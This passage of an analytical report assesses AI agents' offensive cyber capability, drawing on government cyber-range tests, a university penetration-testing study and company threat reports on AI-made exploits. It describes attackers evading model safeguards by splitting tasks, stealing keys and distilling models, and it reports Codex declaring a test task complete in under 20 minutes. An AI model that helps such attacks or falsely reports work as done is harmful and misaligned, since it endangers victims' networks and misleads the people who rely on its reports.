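Agents generally got further when they could use more tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expects that it would have improved further with more. Failure at this limit therefore doesn't prove that the model could never succeed.

At list prices, a full attempt on The Last Ones cost about 85 dollars with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. Twenty hours of a professional's time at 60 dollars an hour would cost 1,200 dollars. But the average attempt with each of these models fell short of a complete attack, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but they would achieve nothing if they all stalled at the same step.

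Repetition helps much more when failure is partly a matter of chance. A model with a 30 per cent chance of finishing on each attempt has about an 83 per cent chance of finishing at least once in five independent attempts. Testers restore the simulated network after each attempt, but a real attacker can't reset the victim's network, and each failed attempt may alert the victim.

### Time horizons

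The institute had only two ranges in May 2026, too few to estimate a trend. It estimates trends from a larger set of shorter tasks instead, by calculating a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a chosen success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

Models generally succeed less often at longer tasks. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long an expert takes, at which a curve fitted to the model's results predicts an 80 per cent success rate. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a horizon of 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, so the model should succeed at four out of five similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model may take more or less time than the expert.

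If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months:

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025 the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly a factor of 6 in a year. That estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

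These tasks are not enough to measure how much better the two models are. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth every time after the institute lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a time horizon. Any precise horizon for either model would therefore depend more on the limits of the test than on the model's ability.

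Other researchers have found similar rates of growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research calculated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus estimated the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours.

The horizons themselves are much harder to compare between studies. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) cited his June 2025 estimate that the best models had a 50 per cent horizon of 6 minutes, doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, the horizon should have been about 18 minutes when Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026, but Lyptus found ten times that. Progress may have sped up, but different tasks and conditions probably explain much of the gap, since Peters gave models only one attempt at each task. A claim that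 AI can do "three-hour hacking tasks" cannot be interpreted without the success rate, the token limit and the type of task.

The tasks are also mostly self-contained, so they resemble puzzles more than intrusions. A model with a three-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything an intruder could do in three hours inside an unfamiliar company.

### Zero Energy

The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and hoped it would remain difficult for some time. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network follows many standard security practices, and the designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find, although they had done so in The Last Ones.

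Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time the AI Security Institute used it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Twelve successes are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds, though they don't prove that it always does. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 attempts only about once in twenty such tests.

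Headlines quoted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of 168 dollars, compared with 42.6 hours and 429 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months spent building the test. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

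GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though the institute says it might have succeeded with more time, tokens or different instructions. Part of the apparent leap within a few months, from no successes to success on every attempt, may come from scoring only complete solutions, because a modest improvement at one decisive step could turn every failure into a success.

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. This is good evidence that agents can do more than follow familiar procedures. The tests don't measure how useful the public versions are to criminals, because the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

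A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The test is therefore stronger evidence about moving through a network than about getting in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version. This limitation may matter little for many victims, because attackers like the one in the FortiGate campaign get in by guessing passwords.

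### Adding defenders

Nobody monitored The Last Ones, and an agent was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real network. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no team to investigate alerts or shut the intruder out. It also had no cloud systems or real users, and was smaller than most company networks. A small network isn't obviously easier to attack, because it has fewer weaknesses to find as well as less to search.

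The lack of defenders makes the ranges easier, but it is also fairly realistic for many companies. The intruders Mandiant investigated went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours. If nobody at the furniture wholesaler reads the security alerts at the weekend, an agent could start on Friday evening and finish long before Monday. The comparison is rough, because a noisy agent might attract attention sooner than those intruders did.

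*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested an attacking AI agent on a simulated network with and without a defender. Without one, the agent took over every machine. When a second AI agent defended the network, the attacker's success fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the conditions. Active defence can therefore stop an agent that would otherwise take over the whole network, but 55 per cent success still means serious damage. Better models will strengthen both agents, and we can't tell from these results which side will gain more.

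An ordinary company may be defended by a commercial product that monitors its computers for suspicious behaviour, rather than by an AI agent working around the clock. Prinos and Brush (2026), of the security company Horizon3.ai, designed a test that uses Microsoft's version of such a product. An AI agent configures the product, and then Horizon3.ai's automated attack system tries to get past it. The test is meant to evaluate the defending agent, but tests like this could also show which attacks still work against products that companies use.

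Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI agents also achieved every objective in eight scenarios that the consultancy Booz Allen gave them in an isolated industrial network in a laboratory. The agents took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised device at the edge of the network to the industrial control network, and they also moved physical equipment.

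Claude never got past the gateway in the Monterrey case, so that case left open whether a model could operate industrial systems once it had access. The Booz Allen test shows that by October 2026 models could operate at least some unfamiliar ones. But Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, which gives it a commercial interest in the finding, and a laboratory test can't show whether staff at a working plant would have noticed and intervened.

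### Agents and professionals on a university network

The British government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. Tests on real systems are riskier because a careless scan can disrupt a service that people depend on. The AI Security Institute used a test copy of its own research platform, where models helped its staff find and fix several faulty settings over two weeks.

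*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford-led test on a live network. Ten professional testers and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. Each had an account with a student's permissions. The professionals worked for up to ten hours, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of work by their own agent system, ARTEMIS. Scores combined the technical difficulty and severity of each participant's findings.

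One version of ARTEMIS came second with 95 points, behind a professional who scored 111 after doing a good deal of research on the network before the test began. ARTEMIS also came second when scored on severity alone and third on difficulty alone, so its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring method. A second version, with the same scaffolding but different models, scored 53 points and beat only half of the professionals. The claim that AI beat nine out of ten experts is therefore true only of the better version, which the researchers ran once.

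The researchers compare some versions of ARTEMIS, which cost 18 dollars an hour, with a professional, who costs 60. The 18-dollar version scored 53 points. The version that came second cost 59 dollars an hour, so in 2025 it was hardly cheaper than a person, although it could run overnight and follow several leads at once.

The agents also made many more false claims. The published percentages imply that the professionals submitted 71 findings, of which 2 were wrong, while all the agents together submitted 41, of which 14 were wrong. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page. The scoring formula does not deduct points for false findings, so a client who had to investigate each one might have ranked the agents lower.

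ARTEMIS had trouble with anything that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious vulnerability that gave them remote control of a Windows machine through such an interface. ARTEMIS examined the same system, reported less important faults and moved on. It did better than the professionals on an old server whose web page would not load in modern browsers. They gave up on the server, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in without a browser.

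The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, including the one on the Windows machine, and it found each of them at least once. Like the agent that got stuck in Yu and colleagues' trial, ARTEMIS had the technical skill but had not noticed where to use it.

The university's network had real security controls, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. They did this for both people and agents, so the comparison was fair, but the test didn't show which would have been caught first. Among the other agents in the study, Claude Code refused the task, and Codex, running GPT-5, marked the task complete in under 20 minutes.

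All of these agents used models from 2025 or earlier. Lin and colleagues expected agents that can operate a screen as people do to overcome many of the problems with graphical interfaces.

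## AI-made exploits for unknown flaws, and access to the models that write them

From early 2024 to early 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google repeatedly reported that language models saved attackers time but gave them no new capabilities. Google and Anthropic then described attackers who had used AI to make exploits for undocumented vulnerabilities. The earlier reports may still have been accurate, since each company could see only part of what attackers were doing. Only some of the new exploits are known to have reached a victim.

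### Two years of "no new capability"

In February 2024 OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups that it linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly used the models to look up public information, translate texts, search for errors in code and write simple scripts. OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for attacks. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), published the same day about the same joint research, reports that Microsoft had not yet seen any particularly novel attack technique resulting from the use of AI.

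The two companies worked together, so their agreement counts as one finding. OpenAI could read what the five groups asked its models, but it could not see how the groups would have managed without the models. Its comparison with ordinary hacking tools came from separate tests it ran with outside experts, which covered only GPT-4.

Google reached a similar conclusion in January 2025 from a larger sample. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that state hacking groups from more than 20 countries had misused Google's model Gemini without finding new techniques or vulnerabilities. Google's analysts told Computer Weekly that the groups used it for troubleshooting, research and generating text, but that they saw no "indications of them developing novel capabilities". This is probably a fair description of how the groups used Gemini, but it is weaker evidence about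 their most secret work, because a group with a valuable exploit has good reason not to show it to an American company's chatbot.

In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains. It listed five malicious programs with new AI features, three of which attackers had used in real operations. One was PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine. While running on a victim's computer, it used a language model to generate commands for collecting system information and copying documents, then ran them. The design was new, but spies had used malware to copy documents for decades, and APT28 could have written the commands into the program beforehand.

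Google's wording also varied. In the full report, Google described attackers as "deploying" AI-enabled malware in active operations. Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, wrote on the same day that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" it (Joyce 2025, in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*). Google still classed one China-linked group's use of Gemini as a productivity gain.

By February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was applying a higher standard. It said it had not seen state hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". A group could have made many new exploits without meeting that standard. The statement also didn't cover criminals, and three months later Google reported a zero-day exploit that criminals had made with AI.

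In the same report, Google wrote that it had found a tool advertising autonomous agents but no evidence that anyone had used such capabilities in real attacks. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described GTG-1002, whose agents ran on Claude. Google may have meant only the advertised tool. Even so, when a supplier finds no evidence, that finding covers only its own models and the servers and victims its analysts have examined.

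### The criminals' zero-day of May 2026

On 11 May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Prominent criminals had planned together to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code from a phone) in a popular free program for administering computer systems through a web browser.

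The criminals still needed a valid username and password for each victim. This limits the exploit less than it might seem, because criminals have stolen passwords in bulk. The second check stops a stolen password from working on its own, so an exploit that removes the check makes those passwords useful again. The FortiGate attacker, for example, got in only where owners had not set up a second check.

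Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini, so it could not look up their requests in its records. It inferred from the script that they had used AI. The script was full of explanatory notes, had detailed help menus, followed a textbook style and included a severity score that a model had apparently made up.

The severity score is better evidence that a model wrote the script than the tidy code and helpful comments are. Vulnerabilities normally get a score after somebody reports them, and nobody had reported this one. A human author could have scored it, but would have had little reason to in a script meant for attacks. A model trained on thousands of published vulnerability reports could easily add a score because most of those reports have one.

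These signs suggest that a model wrote the script, but they don't show that it found the vulnerability. Google has "high confidence" that AI helped with both the discovery and the exploit. It bases the claim about discovery partly on the type of vulnerability, a mistake in the program's logic. Conventional search tools tend to miss such mistakes because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. Language models are better at comparing what a developer intended with what the code does. But people have always found logic errors by reading code, so Google's confidence seems better founded for the exploit than for the discovery.

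It is also doubtful whether the exploit hurt anyone. Google reports no victim. It alerted the program's maker and thinks it "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the maker has issued a fix and that the criminals' own errors probably made the exploit harder to use successfully, so "working" in the headline needs some qualification.

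State groups were also using AI to build up their stock of exploits. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Google thinks this work would be impractical without AI. Using AI this way could make a group much more productive even if it yields no zero-days.

### From possible flaws to exploited ones

A claim that AI has "found a zero-day" may mean that a model has reported a possible flaw, that somebody has made an exploit work on a test copy, or that an attacker has used the exploit on a victim. Models report flaws that don't exist, and an exploit that works in a laboratory may fail on a customer's machine that is configured differently.

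Anthropic described all three stages in September 2026. Its main example is GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that kept written records for its agents. The members probably lived in Changsha, in southern China. Two were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive operations job at another. The group had Claude search around the clock for vulnerabilities in security products and network appliances, such as firewalls. The agents proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and revised them until one worked on a copy of the product in the group's laboratory.

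In one month, one of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances. Anthropic doesn't say how many were real. In the Stanford-led test of 2025, about 18 per cent of the leading agent system's findings were false. At that rate, about ten of every twelve findings would be real, but this is only an illustration because the test used different tasks and older models.

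The group got further with some of its other findings. It confirmed several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product used by companies to detect intruders. It also had working exploits for several families of appliances and tried to break into the same appliances at government organisations in several countries. Anthropic doesn't say whether those attempts used the new exploits or whether any succeeded.

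GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations and stole data, including student records from an education company and citizens' addresses from a South-East Asian government agency. But Anthropic does not connect these thefts to a zero-day. It says the group's methods of entry included automated exploitation, weak or stolen passwords, and exposed control panels.

Anthropic argues that attackers used to be limited by a shortage of working exploits and of skilled people to use them. The GTG-10007 case is fairly good evidence that AI can ease the shortage of exploits, since a few people, some of them still students, were running a continuous research programme. It is weaker evidence that AI can replace skill, because one member was interviewing for a job in offensive operations, which suggests prior expertise. Anthropic says that Claude meaningfully accelerated the research, but nobody knows how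 many vulnerabilities the group would have found without AI.

The clearest case of an attacker using such an exploit is GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, to become an administrator without a valid password. They developed, debugged and tested the exploit with Claude in one session, and it worked against at least four victims' websites.

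Anthropic doesn't say who first noticed the flaw. If the activist already knew of it, Claude still helped with a zero-day by helping turn it into a working exploit, but that is a smaller achievement than finding one. The exploit also accounts for only part of the harm. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, and took about 140,000 records, some with people's political opinions, from a campaign platform that had left a search function exposed. They combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows of data, including material from older leaks, in a search engine that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement by name. Building the search engine required no zero-day, and it may do more lasting damage than the break-ins.

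The table shows how far each of these exploits got. It also includes the vulnerability in medical-imaging software that agents found while attacking universities in East Asia.

| Case | Possible flaws | Tests before use | Use against victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' login exploit | one | not reported | planned, no known victim |
| GTG-10007, network appliances | more than a dozen in one month | working exploits for several product families | attempts on the same appliances, no reported success |
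| GTG-10007, security product | several | several confirmed in the group's laboratory | not reported |
| GTG-50029, WordPress | one | tested with Claude's help | at least four websites |
| Agents at East Asian universities | one | not reported | one university, probably a second |

The cases with known victims show that AI sometimes gives attackers new exploits, and not all of them rely on judging a script's style. In GTG-50029's case, Anthropic had the conversations in which the activist and Claude developed the exploit. The activist's attacks took place at about the time of Google's announcement, so the criminals' exploit was the first that Google had identified but may not have been the first that anyone used.

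The older finding still describes most attacks fairly well. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist of Google as saying in September that attackers' operations "have benefited" from AI. Matthews reports that in November Hultquist still described attackers as mostly exploiting known flaws, which AI can help them do. But counts of zero-days are probably too low, because a victim who doesn't know a vulnerability exists may never work out how the intruder got in.

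### What the strongest models can find

Anthropic's September cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company's stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, did better on the AI Security Institute's hacking puzzles and simulated networks.

Those results are better evidence of exploiting flaws than of discovering them, because the testers had planted the flaws. Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved every time, is closer to a test of discovery because its designers had not planted a route. But finding something new is easier in a small simulated company than in a web browser that experts have examined for twenty years.

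Software makers have begun to use the models on programs of that kind. VulnCheck's *AI-assisted vulnerability discovery* quotes a statement that Anthropic's partners applied an early version of Mythos Preview to the Firefox browser. VulnCheck also found that public disclosures of vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser had risen by 563 per cent. It suspects that a combination of Mythos and Google's own models caused the rise, but it has no confirmation. A change in how Google reports vulnerabilities could also account for some of the rise.

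Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from statistics on disclosure and exploitation that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both. Such statistics help show that more flaws are coming to light, but are much less useful for working out who found a particular flaw with AI, or whether attackers or defenders are gaining more.

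Finding a flaw helps defenders only when somebody installs the fix, and programs like exploit_agent turn published fixes into exploits. If a software maker uses AI to find and repair a hundred flaws, customers who don't install the updates have a hundred more known vulnerabilities. This is less of a problem for browsers, which usually update themselves, than for firewalls or old servers.

### Keeping the strongest models from attackers

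Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos Preview and, through Project Glasswing, lets selected organisations use it so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. VulnCheck reports that Google has confirmed it is taking part. AI companies also run trusted-access programmes that let security professionals who have proved their identity use abilities the companies withhold from other users.

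The case for restricting access to these models is strongest where a few organisations can fix software that nearly everyone uses. A flaw that Google repairs in Chrome is soon gone from most computers. The case is weaker for small programs, whose developers may not have access to the models. The agents at the East Asian university found their zero-day in a free program for medical images, which is unlikely to rank high on any list of critical software. Restriction also keeps the best tools from honest testers who can't prove their credentials or don't work for a chosen company.

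Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. Safeguards may well be the reason, but there are other possible explanations. Mythos Preview became known only in April, so the finding covers less than five months for that model, and few people could use it. An attacker might also have escaped notice by splitting a task into harmless-looking requests. The finding would be more informative if Anthropic published how many suspicious requests its safeguards had blocked.

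Attackers may also have had little need for the restricted models. GTG-50029 and GTG-10007 made their exploits with models that Anthropic sells to the public. Restricting the strongest model can prevent only the attacks that require it, and the published cases don't show how many do. The restriction probably matters most for heavily examined software, where weaker models fail.

Anthropic mentions one exception to its finding, a case of illicit distillation involving its strongest models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a similar attempt in February. Somebody had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to copy its reasoning in other languages. Google says its systems detected the attempt in real time. It attributes such copying to private companies and researchers,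 and saw no state hacking group attack its models directly.

Neither company reports that anyone copied hacking skills this way. But a developer who trains a model on Claude's answers doesn't have to copy Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic can't ban people from using the copy. Distillation could therefore weaken restrictions on access even if no attacker logs in to the restricted model.

### Stolen and resold access

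Some attackers use models under another customer's name. GTG-50029, an activist, ran a month-long campaign entirely on AI keys stolen from files that their owners had accidentally made public. Anthropic points out that thieves can also sell such keys.

Stolen keys weaken verification programmes. A supplier can check a customer's identity carefully when they sign up, but a thief with the customer's key gets the same access without being checked. The supplier then has to notice a change in how the account is used. This is difficult if the owner is a security company that tests other people's networks every day, since its normal requests resemble an attacker's.

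At least one attacker tried to reach a model that was not yet public. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into giving up its keys. The criminal then used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. According to Anthropic, the criminal wanted access to a pre-release Claude model and tried more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed.

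The restriction held in this case even though the criminal stole working keys. An ordinary customer's key gives access only to the models the customer may use, so stealing more of these keys would not have helped, though a key from an organisation with early access might have. Anthropic says groups are now trying to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Every organisation that joins a programme like Glasswing can repair more software, but attackers can also target its keys and employees.

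Google has seen the same trade, with attackers stealing access to paid AI services and cloud computing (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). This supports Anthropic's account, because Google draws on its own investigations as well as its records of Gemini's use.

Criminals who buy access can't be sure which model they are getting. GTG-50021, a group that speaks Russian and Ukrainian, sold cheap access to "Claude" but connected customers to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox relied on commercial models, although its sellers advertised it to criminals as an independent one. Such a service is easier to disrupt than it looks, because the companies that provide the commercial models can cut it off.

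### Models that anyone can download

Suppliers can't cut off users who run open-weight models on their own machines. The AI Security Institute estimated in July that these models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, keeping a new closed model from attackers gives defenders about half a year before something similar is available to everyone.

Half a year is enough time for a software maker to fix a flaw and for a diligent customer to install the fix. But Verizon's figures on slow patching suggest that many organisations would still be exposed when the head start ended. The maker also has to find the right flaws in that time, because any flaw that nobody found with Mythos Preview remains open to the first attacker with an equally good model.

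Makers of open-weight models can try to leave dangerous abilities out. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent without the removal and 33 per cent for its predecessor.

The removal therefore reduced the gain from a possible 57.5 percentage points to 48, so the model kept about five sixths of the improvement. However, the share of tasks it failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, which could matter in an attack that needs many successes in a row. With ten independent steps at those rates and no second attempts, the chance of completing all ten would fall from about 37 to 12 per cent. Agents can usually try again, so the real effect is probably smaller.

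The result suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from general coding skill, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at its main job. People with enough computing power may also be able to restore some of what Moonshot left out by training the open-weight model further. One test is limited evidence for either point, and its score does not measure how many zero-days a model can find.

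Hardware still limits attackers who want to run such models privately, as it limited the operator of BOSSAI in Taiwan. A richer group could afford better machines, and a group that steals cloud computing may not have to pay for them.
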